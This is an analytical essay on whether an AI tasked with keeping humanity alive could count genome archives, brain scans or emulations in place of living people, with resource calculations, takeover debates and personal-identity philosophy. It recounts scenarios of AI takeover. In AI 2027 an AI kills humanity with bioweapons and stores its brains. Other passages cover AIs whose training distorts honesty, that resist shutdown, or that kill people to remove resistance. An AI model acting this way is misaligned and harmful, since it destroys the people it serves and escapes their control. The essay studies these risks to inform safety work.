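# Stored Copies and Simulations as Substitutes for Living Humans under an AI's Survival Criterion

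## What it means for an AI to keep humanity alive

An artificial intelligence with the task of keeping humanity alive needs a survival criterion, which is a test for whether humanity, or a particular person, still exists. If the criterion is loose, something other than living humans may meet it, such as an archive of genomes, a set of brain scans, or a population of simulated people. Anything that an AI counts in place of living humans is a substitute. An AI that accepted a substitute could let every living person die, or kill them, and still record its task as done.

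*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in story form, has two endings, and in one of them an AI kills humanity but keeps scans of human brains. In this "race" ending, American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments believe wants their countries and everyone else to flourish. By mid-2030 the remaining humans are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Consensus-1 spreads biological weapons through the major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors. Robots then scan the brains of the dead and keep the copies "for future study or revival". By 2035 a memory bank holds the genomes of all animals and plants, including humans, with brain scans "when appropriate". Elsewhere, bioengineered human-like creatures, which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe as being to humans what corgis are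 to wolves, sit in office-like rooms and approve excitedly of everything they see on their screens.

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but it presents its story as one possible future and warns that its authors' uncertainty grows sharply after 2026. The memory bank therefore serves here as an example for testing a criterion, not as evidence that a real AI would keep one.

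### Whether the memory bank would count

A survival criterion usually requires that at least *N* members of *H* exist at every future time, where *H* is the category of things the AI treats as human. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining *H*.

| What *H* covers | Present in 2035 in the "race" ending? |
|---|---|
| Living members of *Homo sapiens* as we know them | No |
| Running emulations of human brains | None that the story mentions |
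| Human genomes | Yes, in the memory bank |
| Records of individual human brains | Yes, from the victims whom the robots scanned |
| Living creatures of human stock | Perhaps, in the office rooms |

So an AI ordered to preserve humanity could call this a success if its *H* covered genomes or brain records. Raising *N* would not help, because files are easy to copy. The office creatures may satisfy even a criterion that requires living animals of the right species, since many zoologists class the corgi and the wolf as one species.

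Goals that don't require any people to exist fail more crudely, because an AI can meet them by killing everyone. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) quote an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which an AI with the goal of making all people happy does this, because with zero people around all of them are happy. In logic, any statement about every member of an empty group is true. Aliman and Kester point out that a goal based on better psychology, such as making all people flourish, has the same flaw. A survival criterion avoids it by requiring that people exist, so what the criterion protects depends entirely on how "people" is defined.

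### What each substitute keeps

Among substitutes for living humans, a genome archive preserves the least of each person. It stores inherited DNA sequences but nothing the person learned or experienced. Identical twins have nearly identical genomes and are still two people. At best, an archive could be used to make new humans.

A preserved brain is a brain that has been frozen or chemically fixed. If the preservation is good, it keeps the physical structure in which most neuroscientists would look for a person's memories and habits. A brain scan keeps only data about that structure. Its core would be a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them. Some methods obtain the connectome by destructive scanning, which destroys the brain as it records it, so a living person would die during the scan. In *AI 2027*, people die before their brains are scanned.

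Genome archives, preserved brains and brain scans are all stored copies, meaning inactive records in which nobody is thinking or feeling anything. A stored copy is also a restorable backup if someone could actually produce a living or running person from it. The phrase "study or revival" blurs that difference, because study needs only a record, while revival also needs enough information in the record, the machinery to use it, and an agent that decides to do so. By 2035 in the story, no revival has taken place, and the story describes the genomes and scans as "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era".

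An emulation is a running computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain, and people who hope for one expect it to have the person's memories, skills and personality. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, hopes to be emulated himself, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space*. He does not expect freezing to save him, because the ability to revive a frozen body "isn't really on the horizon". The magazine adds that he would be immortal only as long as someone kept the power on, which is true of every running substitute. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes moving a mind off the biological brain either by gradually replacing the brain's parts or by scanning it and loading the scan into a computer. Whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be the same person are separate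 questions. A single scan can start any number of emulations, so one person could have two or more continuations at the same time, which is called branching.

A behavioural simulation is also a running program, but its makers build it from records of what a person said and did, such as letters, recordings and messages, without modelling the brain. It reproduces the person's manner of speaking and some of their opinions. An AI that checked for survivors by talking to them might not be able to tell the simulation from a brain emulation.

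### Perverse instantiation

The fear that an AI might settle for stored copies or simulations of humans comes from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called perverse instantiation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's entry *Perverse instantiation* defines this as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. The theme is much older. In *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) traces it to genies and King Midas, and finds it applied to AI by 1947, in the story *With Folded Hands*.

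Bostrom states a goal, shows how an AI could satisfy it badly, then rewords the goal and shows how the AI could satisfy the new version badly too. John Danaher summarises one example for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin. When the programmers rule out direct interference with the muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is instead to "make us happy", the AI implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres and keeps them in a permanent "bliss loop".

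In other cases that Bostrom describes, the people are no longer there. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of the book, recounts one in which an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure fills vats with trillions of human dopamine circuits and continually doses them with bliss-inducing chemicals. Bostrom also imagines an AI that aims to maximise pleasure in the universe and builds digital minds to feel it. For efficiency, it leaves out every faculty that its definition of pleasure does not require, including memory and sensory perception.

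That last case applies to survival almost unchanged. The AI starts from the definition and removes whatever doesn't count toward meeting it. If the goal is to keep human minds in existence, the AI can first do away with the body. If the definition doesn't require the minds to be active, the AI can then stop running them and keep only a file, which takes far fewer resources to maintain than a person does.

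Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, raises the same problem with paperclips. An AI that maximises them has to decide whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether clips in a computer-simulated world count. He adds that the AI would be considerably less threatening if a paperclip had to have a realistic chance of being useful, since the AI would then have to leave some paper in the world and someone to clip it. Similarly, a rule that nothing counts as a human unless it can live a human life would exclude every stored copy.

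Bostrom agrees that a superintelligent machine would know what its makers meant. But its goal is to make us happy, so it "will care about what we meant only instrumentally", for example to keep up appearances until nobody can stop it.

Critics have challenged the assumption that somebody writes the goal down and the machine takes it literally. Danaher mentions Richard Loosemore's objection that the argument presupposes one style of AI, which developers need not follow. Petersen goes further and argues that nobody can write a complex goal into a machine ahead of time, so the machine has to learn it. In his view, learning a final goal means reasoning about how it coheres with one's other beliefs and desires, and ethical behaviour can come from that reasoning. On this account, an AI that had learned the word "humanity" from the way people use it would also have learned that nobody regards a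 copy stored on a hard drive as a surviving human.

This is a good objection to the literal-minded genie, and it fits the way developers now make AI systems, which is by training, but the loophole could still appear during training. *AI 2027* supposes that a trained model at first grasps ordinary concepts about as well as people do, and that later training for success at long tasks distorts whichever concepts get in the way. Its example is honesty, where the model stops counting a convenient turn of phrase as a lie. "Alive" could be distorted in the same way in an AI for which living people are an obstacle. The mechanism is a guess, and extending it to survival is a further guess, but together they describe how the loophole could arise without any clumsy wording at the start.

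### Three reasons an AI might keep an archive

An AI could end up with an archive and no living humans for very different reasons, and people discussing the subject often conflate them.

In a true loophole, the AI sincerely pursues human survival, but its criterion for survival also accepts a substitute. Because the substitute takes the fewest resources, the AI creates an archive instead of keeping people alive, and the archive fully meets its criterion.

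An AI that cares slightly about humans may understand that an archive is worse than living people and still keep only the archive, because it gives the difference too little weight to give up land, energy or a breathable atmosphere for it.

An AI may also store humans for its own use without having any goal that concerns their survival. Grace lists several motives that Bostrom gives for simulating people or other beings that matter morally. The AI might want to learn human psychology, and destroy the simulated people once it has; to hold hostages for blackmail; or to make minds outside its control unsure whether they are themselves simulations. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulated beings "mind crime".

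The cases differ in what the AI would prefer if keeping every living person alive took no resources. The AI that cares slightly would keep everyone. The AI with the loophole would have no preference between the people and the archive, and the AI that stores humans for use would keep whichever was more useful. Better wording of the survival criterion can close the loophole, but it cannot make an AI care more, and an AI that never adopted the criterion has no reason to follow it.

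The ending of *AI 2027* is a case of storage for use, although readers could easily mistake it for the loophole. Consensus-1 inherits its values from earlier AIs, including Agent-4, whose drives amount to doing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. Those drives include almost no concern for human preferences, much as most people have almost none for the preferences of insects. The public goal of universal flourishing was a sham, so the AI had no real commitment to reinterpret. The word "revival" leaves a little room for some kind of regard for humans, but *AI 2027* does not say whom a revival would benefit. The office creatures are the closest thing to a loophole in the story, because some of Agent-4's drives call for approval, or something like it, and a creature that approves of everything satisfies them.

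### Whether emulations would leave humanity extinct

The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls an AI technology prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the change. It defines a prepotent technology as misaligned if it brings about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Critch and Krueger chose survival as the threshold because it is relatively concrete and most people can agree on it.

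However, Critch and Krueger list the question of what constitutes a human among the debates they leave out. They cite Hans Moravec, who described people replacing themselves with digital emulations of their minds, and Robin Hanson, who described an economy in which emulations do most of the work. They do not say whether humanity would be extinct if emulations kept running after the last biological human was gone. They suspect that the answer makes little difference to most present-day approaches to safety, but allow that it could become important later.

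"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" leaves open whether emulations count as humans. That is reasonable for a survey of research directions, but it leaves the paper's definition of misalignment unsettled. If an AI replaces everybody with an emulation and then lets the air turn poisonous, it is misaligned in the worst degree if only biological humans count, but meets the survival criterion if emulations count too. The answer also affects the paper's argument that prepotent AI is dangerous by default, because humans have narrow needs (oxygen, liquid water, tolerable temperatures, complex food) while machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Emulations have the needs of machines, so an AI that counts them as human will classify many more futures as survivable and have less reason to protect the air.

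Moravec's people also choose to be replaced, while the victims in *AI 2027* do not. Critch and Krueger note elsewhere that humanity could die out despite being able to prevent it at every point, and they advise readers who care about this to read "human extinction" in places as involuntary extinction. Someone can accept a world of people who volunteered to become emulations and still reject a world of scans from the dead, even if the files are identical.

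That difference lies in how the later population came from the earlier one, so a definition of "human" cannot capture it. The survival criterion also needs a continuity clause, which states how present humans must be connected to whatever later counts as humanity. Even the strictest biological definition needs this clause. Without it, an AI could let everyone now alive die, grow a few thousand new people from the genome archive, and truthfully report that living members of *Homo sapiens* exist.

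## Cost arguments: why a stored copy could beat a living human

An AI that has to keep humanity alive, and that wants its resources for other things as well, has a reason to meet the survival criterion as cheaply as it can. Let *x* stand for anything the AI could maintain in order to meet it, such as a living population, an archive of scans or a running simulation. Write *c*(*x*) for what *x* costs the AI, and let *S*(*x*) be true if *x* satisfies the criterion. The AI's problem is then:

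*minimise c(x) over all x for which S(x) is true*

The solution is the cheapest thing that *S* admits, so the wording of *S* decides who lives.

If *S* admits an archive that uses fewer resources than a living population, the AI will give up every living human for it, whether the saving is half or one part in a trillion. Loosening the criterion never helps the living, because the AI can still choose anything the old wording admitted and will switch to a new option only if it uses fewer resources. Tightening the criterion may also fail. If the programmers exclude archives, the AI moves to the remaining option that uses the fewest resources, which could be a simulation. If they exclude everything except *N* living members of *Homo sapiens*, it keeps exactly *N* of them and uses only the resources needed to keep them breathing.

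The cost *c*(*x*) includes upkeep, building scanners, and killing people who resist. Living people mostly feed themselves, but the land and sunlight they use to do so also count as a cost to the AI, because it could put those resources to other uses.

### Storage and power

A rough calculation shows which substitutes need fewer resources than living people. Its inputs are assumptions, mostly round figures for present technology, except for the power a human body uses.

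A human genome has about 3.1 billion bases. Each base is one of four letters and takes 2 bits to store, so a genome fills about 0.8 gigabytes. Genomes for all 8.2 billion people would fill 6.6 exabytes (6.6 billion gigabytes), or about 360,000 tape cartridges of 18 terabytes each. An AI whose criterion required only "the human genome" would need a single file, which fits on a memory card.

If a brain scan takes 1 petabyte (a million gigabytes) per person, scans of the whole population would come to about 8 yottabytes and fill some 460 billion of the same cartridges. Nobody can yet make such a scan of a human brain, and making that many cartridges would be a very large industrial project.

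Once the tapes are on the shelf, they need little power. Suppose the AI copies every tape once a decade, before the data decay, using pairs of drives in which each drive draws 30 watts and handles 400 megabytes a second. Copying one person's petabyte takes a pair about a month and uses an average of half a watt over the ten years. Storing the same scan on 50 hard drives that idle at 5 watts each would draw 250 watts all the time.

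In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky estimates that a living body runs on about 100 watts, or roughly 800 gigawatts for everyone. People also heat homes, travel and run factories, and world energy use averages about 2.4 kilowatts per person. If a running emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations a second and its hardware performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, it uses about 700,000 watts.

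| What the AI keeps | Power per person | Power for 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Genome on tape | Under a millionth of a watt | 3 kilowatts |
| Brain scan on tape | 0.5 watts | 4 gigawatts |
| Living body, metabolism only | 100 watts | 820 gigawatts |
| Brain scan on idling hard drives | 250 watts | 2 terawatts |
| Living person at present energy use | 2.4 kilowatts | 20 terawatts |
| Running emulation | 700 kilowatts | 6,000 terawatts |

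A scan stored on tape uses about 1/200 as much power as a human body and about 1/5,000 as much as a person's total energy use at present. This lower power use depends on keeping the archive dormant, since a scan on drives that stay switched on uses more power than a body. A running emulation uses 7,000 times as much power as a body and 300 times as much as a person's total energy use at present.

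On such hardware, an AI that had to choose between living people and running emulations would keep the people. A criterion that required minds to be running would therefore protect living humans for a while, but only because emulations would use more electricity. The protection would end once hardware improved about 300-fold, or a little over eight doublings, to roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. To beat the 100 watts used by a human body alone, hardware would have to reach 10¹⁶ operations per joule, which would take nearly thirteen doublings. The protection would also end if emulations needed less computation. At 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, an emulation would already draw about as much power as a person does now.

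The AI could also run its emulations slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, an emulation would have less than nine hours of experience per calendar year and, if power falls in proportion to speed, would draw 700 watts. Unless the criterion sets a minimum speed, it gives the AI no reason not to slow the emulations further.

A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates how the two might compare near the limits of physics. The commenter assumes that matter could perform at least 10³⁵ operations a second per kilogram, and that keeping an 80-kilogram human minimally comfortable requires 100 times their weight in matter. That matter could instead perform about 10³⁹ operations each second, which the commenter equates with three billion years of work by all existing computers. At 10¹⁸ operations a second per emulation, it could run nearly 10²¹ emulations.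 The commenter concludes that an AI which had taken over would not keep humans who weren't uploaded. That follows if the AI puts every kilogram to its most productive use, but an AI that places some value on the living people would have to weigh that value against the computing.

### Stored people cannot resist

An AI might prefer stored people to living ones even if storing them took as many resources as keeping them alive, because stored people can't build a rival AI or sabotage a power station. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a serious problem for the first. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than monitoring all of them while they try to evade it.

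This motive adds a term to the formula, *r*(*x*), for the risk that *x* poses to the AI, so the AI minimises *c*(*x*) + *r*(*x*). The risk is above zero for a living population, practically zero for an archive that nobody else can reach, and very low for emulations that the AI can pause at will. An AI worried about its safety might therefore choose emulations even on hardware that makes their *c*(*x*) high.

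One commenter answered Soares that policing humans would take few resources, since several superintelligent guards for every person would not use much more energy than the person's own metabolism. That assumes very efficient hardware. On the figures above, a single guard that needed as much computing as an emulation would draw as much power as 7,000 human bodies. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, also replying to Soares, makes a version of this claim that avoids the objection, because he compares the resources needed with everything the AI owns. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion.

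Christiano accepts that killing most people might be a weak AI's easiest way to win a conflict. The security motive is thus strongest early on, when the AI is also least likely to have machines that can scan billions of brains. An AI that killed people at that stage might be able to keep only their genomes and whatever else it could recover from the bodies. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people late, when the robots that do the scanning already exist.

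Killing people has its own risks for an AI. In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, Matthew Barnett argues that human resistance would deter an AI if it caused losses greater than what the AI would gain by killing people. He thinks that gain is small, so even limited resistance could be enough. Others in the discussion answered that an AI with sufficiently advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone without a fight and with almost no losses. Under either view, the archive takes few resources to keep in the long run, but under Barnett's the AI may have to risk a war to replace living people with it.

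### The cost as a share of everything

A few terawatts would be almost nothing to an AI that expects to use the output of many stars, though they are a lot to a present-day government. Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. He thinks the main drawback of sparing them is delay. Industry that grew as fast as possible would ruin the human habitat, and keeping Earth livable might slow that growth by closer to a month than a year. Soares also mentions the energy an AI could get by burning the biosphere, which Christiano considers negligible compared with the delay.

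Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reached similar figures in September 2025. He expects keeping physical humans alive to slow industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. Even a short delay would leave a patient AI with fewer resources, because the expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach while it waits. Preserving Earth as well would use more, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping humans only as uploads (his word for emulations) might use about a trillionth.

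Space and energy for people matter much less on this scale. Greenblatt says that giving humans an entire star after a few decades would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources. He also suggests that an AI could shorten the delay by expanding at full speed until it could build shelters, then moving people into them before continuing. It would pause during the move if environmental damage would otherwise kill them first. This would keep people alive, though it might destroy the oceans.

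Suppose an AI encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures all its light. Yudkowsky puts the energy lost by leaving a hole for sunlight to reach Earth at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. His figure for human bodies, 800 gigawatts, is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of that output, or roughly 200,000 times less. Growing food wastes energy, so the real ratio would be smaller, but the comparison shows why an AI might give people a shelter without preserving the planet for them.

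Greenblatt's figure of a trillionth for uploads seems too low for an emulation that draws 700 kilowatts, unless the AI has far better hardware or power hardly matters to the total. In the comments on his post, Greenblatt takes the second view. He says that the AI's main loss from uploading people is the delay while it rounds them up and scans them before they die, and that this delay seems comparable to the delay for moving them into shelters. If so, uploading people would save the AI little compared with sheltering them, and most of the thousandfold difference between a billionth and a trillionth disappears in that case. The argument for a genome archive is unaffected, because collecting genomes does not require scanning anybody's brain.

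### Whether slight concern is enough

If keeping people alive takes so few resources, an AI that cared about them only slightly might do it. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more on minor goals, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relies on a similar degree of concern, enough to keep humanity from extinction if doing so is "trivially cheap and completely safe to ensure". These two conditions correspond to the cost and risk terms in the formula.

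Greenblatt gives rough probabilities for the argument in notes he describes as low-effort and very speculative. Given an AI takeover, he thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation is not enough. This implies about a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is enough. He still expects about half of all people to die after a takeover, partly because a small motivation would do little to stop killings that helped the AI gain power. He counts uploading people as death if they would not accept it even on reflection.

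Christiano also describes when a small motivation to spare humans would fail. An impatient AI might regard a month's delay as a serious loss. An AI might have the motivation but never act on it, as people often do with very small priorities. Several AIs in an industrial race might be unable to coordinate, so any that spared humans would fall behind. He considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' head start adds almost nothing to the AIs' combined resources, but it can give one of them a much larger share.

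Critics object that caring slightly about humans does not imply giving them a fixed share of resources. A commenter on Greenblatt's post who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe might still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that cares slightly about humans can take that galaxy for something it wants more.

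Greenblatt replied that this describes a slight preference, whereas he means a willingness to spend a billionth of one's resources on humans even after learning how much those resources could buy. He says some human concern does work this way, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The critic thinks this is a habit of human minds and of groups that share power, and that AIs trained by reinforcement learning are unlikely to have it. Another commenter calls it scope insensitivity, a failure to care more when the stakes grow, and expects a superintelligence to lack it because the trait would damage many other abilities.

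Another problem with fixed shares is that an AI may care slightly about a great many things. Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight to $77 of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on random purposes, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them. There are far more possible purposes than that, so any particular one would probably get nothing. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, some 0.1% of his wealth, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right.

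In his essay, Yudkowsky is answering only people who think the size of the solar system will protect humanity even from an AI with no concern for it, though critics sometimes read him more broadly. He accepts that an AI that wanted to keep humans alive could easily do so. Christiano, for his part, does not claim that an indifferent AI would spare anyone. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care at all, and so far neither side has shown how to estimate that. Greenblatt later became somewhat less hopeful, estimating about a 35% chance that an AI would intrinsically care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive.

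### Why cheap survival leaves the loophole open

An AI that sincerely wants humanity to survive may still give living people no extra credit. Let *L* be the living population and *A* the cheapest substitute that the criterion admits. Let *w* be the extra value, measured in resources, that the AI places on the people being alive. If *L* costs more than *A*, the AI keeps the living population only if:

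*w > c(L) − c(A)*

Christiano and Greenblatt argue that the right-hand side is very small, so a very small *w* would be enough to keep living people alive. But in a true loophole *w* is exactly zero, so the AI would choose the archive even if it cost only slightly less. Better technology might lower the cost of keeping people alive, but it would save them only if that cost fell to the archive's or below.

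An AI that exploits the loophole can therefore kill people whom a much less well-meaning AI would spare. An AI with no goal of preserving humanity but a faint dislike of killing has a small positive *w*, while *w* is zero for an AI wholly devoted to preserving humanity under a criterion that accepts genomes. The second AI's programmers can protect people from it only by changing the criterion so that *S* rejects the archive, or by giving living humans extra credit.

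An argument about the cost of bringing people back has the same problem. *epistle to the successor*, an open letter to a future AI, warns that an AI which destroyed humanity's ecosystem and later wanted it back would find it costly to resurrect. Leaving the biosphere alone might cost less, and the resurrected humans would be less inclined to trust the AI. This is a good reason for restraint if the AI expects to need living humans again. But an AI whose criterion accepts the archive as it stands never has to revive anyone, so the cost of revival does not enter *c*(*A*).

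Greenblatt's reply about paused uploads depends on a similar assumption, that the AI has some motive to run them. A commenter on his post pointed out that paused uploads take fewer resources than running ones, and that a person who is never unpaused is effectively dead. Greenblatt agreed that this would be death, but said that running some uploads takes so few resources on a cosmic scale that an AI with any motive to do it would. An AI that minimises resource use has no such motive if paused files already satisfy its criterion.

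### Facsimiles

Even an AI that gives extra credit for people may give it for something other than the humans now alive. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he does not count an optimised facsimile of humanity as survival. He compares such an AI with people who decide to preserve the environment and then alter it to suit themselves, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals, so that what they keep is not quite what they set out to preserve. In a Twitter reply to Greenblatt, he added that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably be distorted, and that the people who exist now would probably not be the best way to satisfy them.

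If an AI values something people provide, such as conversation or approval, it will look for whatever supplies the most of it using the fewest resources, and humans did not evolve for that purpose. A commenter on Greenblatt's post compares this to wanting a pet and being content with a plush toy. Another commenter, on Yudkowsky's essay, imagines an AI that wants one particular computation from the human brain and covers the world with chips that imitate only that part. A behavioural simulation could be such a substitute if the AI mainly wanted someone to talk to.

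Greenblatt thinks an AI could plausibly develop a different concern, which is respect for the actual preferences of intelligent beings who already exist. Most of those beings don't want to die, and a facsimile does nothing for them, so an AI with this concern would have to keep the original people alive. Another commenter on Soares's post describes a similar motive as respect for the boundaries of beings that matter morally. An AI with that motive would not create humans if there were none, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those it found.

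Critics in the discussion of Greenblatt's post regard such respect as a very narrow target. One says that if there were good reason to expect it in an AI, the alignment problem would be 90% solved. The reply is that humans put some weight on it, even though it is a narrow target for them too. But humans are only one example, and they evolved among other humans whom they had to deal with repeatedly. Some of that respect may carry over to AIs that learn from human writing, but nobody has shown that it would last once an AI no longer needed human cooperation.

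### Selling backups to aliens

An AI with no concern for humans might still preserve them if others would pay it to. In his case for human survival, Greenblatt gives about 60% of the weight to trade and 40% to intrinsic concern. The buyers could be aliens the AI meets as it expands through space. They could also be distant parties it never contacts, if each side predicts what the other would do and acts as though they had made a bargain. This is called acausal trade. Greenblatt expects some powerful beings somewhere to care about human survival, and preserving humans would cost so little that payment from a few of them might be enough.

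But a buyer may not want living humans. One commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that scans would give the AI more options, because it could offer them to the widest range of customers and rebuild a solar system later for those who wanted one. Some aliens might want humans out of curiosity, and others might prefer a pristine stored copy to a population that had changed over millions of years in poor conditions. Greenblatt finds it surprising that the highest bidder would want something humans would regard as about as bad as death, since he expects much of the demand to come from beings who want to satisfy human preferences.

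In effect, the buyer now writes the survival criterion. If *p*(*L*) is the price that the AI expects for living people and *p*(*A*) the price for an archive, it prefers to keep the people when:

*p(L) − p(A) > c(L) − c(A)*

If the buyers accept scans at the same price, *p*(*L*) − *p*(*A*) is zero and the loophole returns, this time because of the buyers' wording. An AI that is unsure what the buyers want has some reason to keep people alive, because it can scan a living person later but can revive a stored one only if the scan is a restorable backup. It could also scan people and keep them alive, and the extra delay might be small if it had to round them up anyway.

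In 2023, Soares called it plausible that an AI would save human brain-states and sell them to aliens. He was more sceptical in a later reply to Greenblatt, where he doubted that the scenario was more than 50% likely because it is specific and narrow. He also expected most versions of it to involve a step that most people would call death, and asked whether the sold copies would be the same people. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Soares and Yudkowsky call such survival scenarios niche and say that they should not distract from the most likely outcome, in which an AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity.

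That answer is reasonable as a warning to the public, since few people would be comforted to hear that an alien might one day buy a file of their brain. But it does not show that the scenario is improbable, and Soares and Yudkowsky offer no calculation against Greenblatt's. His figures are also guesses. He estimates a 75% chance that trade would give an AI enough reason to keep humans alive, but only if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. A collector who wanted only scans and offered a lot for exclusive copies would be such a competing bidder.

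## Thought experiments: does a person survive as a copy?

An AI that scans people and lets their bodies die has kept them alive only if a person can survive as a copy. The dispute is about numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing, not just exactly alike. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) illustrates the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, while a white ball painted red is still the same ball. A copy could have all of a person's memories and habits, and friends might be unable to tell the two apart, but that alone does not settle whether the person is still alive.

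### Pattern and body

The roboticist Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, defends what he calls pattern identity, the theory most favourable to copies. He holds that a person is "the pattern and the process" going on in their head and body, and that the matter supporting the process is "mere jelly". He compares a person to a sentence printed in many books, which is still one sentence and is lost only when every copy is gone and nobody remembers it. The rival view, which he calls body identity, ties a person to the matter of one particular body. On that view, a machine that takes someone apart and builds a duplicate elsewhere kills them.

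In *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec describes an operation meant to persuade doubters. The patient is awake. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain, writes a program that models that layer, and gives the patient a button that substitutes the program for the layer. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the layer and moves on to the next. Eventually the skull is empty, and the patient's train of thought has moved to a computer without interruption. Moravec thinks scanning the whole brain at once would do just as well, because "a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original".

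But the survival of a person's pattern does not seem to be enough for the person to survive. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, although his pattern would still exist. Moravec could reply that two instances of a pattern are one person until their experiences diverge, but they diverge almost immediately, so this reply would apply to hardly anyone with a living duplicate.

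At the opposite extreme, animalism, which the philosopher Eric Olson defends, holds that each of us is a human organism and exists only as long as that organism does. A file is not an organism, and neither is a computer running an emulation, so an animalist would say that Moravec's patient dies at some point during the operation, even though neither the patient nor the surgeon could tell when.

Parfit's Physical Criterion is less strict, because it requires only that enough of the brain continue to exist to be the brain of a living person. Under this criterion, a person would probably survive if doctors revived their preserved brain in a new body, but would not survive as an emulation.

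### The teletransporter

In Parfit's best-known thought experiment, a traveller to Mars enters a cubicle on Earth and presses a green button. A scanner destroys the traveller's brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The information takes three minutes to reach Mars by radio, and a replicator there builds a brain and body exactly like the traveller's out of new matter. About an hour after the button was pressed, someone wakes up on Mars who remembers pressing it and has the cut the traveller got while shaving that morning.

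Under the Physical Criterion, the traveller has died, since none of the original brain reached Mars. Parfit's Psychological Criterion instead uses direct connections, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or continuing to hold a belief. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if the number of these connections over any day is at least half the daily number in nearly every actual person's life. People forget most of their childhood, so strong connections cannot link a whole life directly. Parfit therefore requires only psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of strong connections.

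The continuity must also have the right kind of cause, and the criterion has three versions that differ on which causes count. Under the narrow version, only the normal cause counts, which involves the continued existence of the brain, so the traveller has died. Under the wide version any reliable cause counts, and under the widest any cause does, so under both the traveller is alive on Mars.

Parfit thinks we need not choose between the versions. He compares the replicator to an artificial eye that gives a blind person the same kind of visual experiences they used to have. Whether or not this counts as seeing, he says, it would be just as good. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object that causes sometimes matter a great deal. For example, we care whether someone says a kind thing out of love or only to avoid hurting our feelings, even if the words are the same. The notes add that Parfit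 invites us to compare survival with vision but gives no argument for the comparison.

Parfit's more radical claim is that relation R is what matters, rather than identity. Relation R is psychological connectedness, continuity, or both, with any cause. In ordinary life, the two nearly always go together, so nobody has to ask which they care about. Parfit (1993) concedes that someone could agree that identity is not what matters and still insist that relation R have its normal cause. He cites Peter Unger, who holds that what matters is that enough of the brain continues to support minimal psychological functioning. Someone could therefore accept Parfit's conclusion about identity and still regard being scanned and destroyed as about as bad as death.

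Parfit also argues that some questions about identity have no answer. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old rules don't cover reconvening the club, there may be no fact about whether this is the same club, even though we know everything that happened. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit applies this to operations that replace 30, 50 or 70 per cent of someone's cells with exact duplicates. He also imagines a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of a person's cells with dissimilar ones, until the result is a replica of Greta Garbo. The person clearly survives at one end of the range and clearly does not at the other. Parfit finds it hard to believe that replacing a few more cells in the middle of the range could make the difference between life and death.

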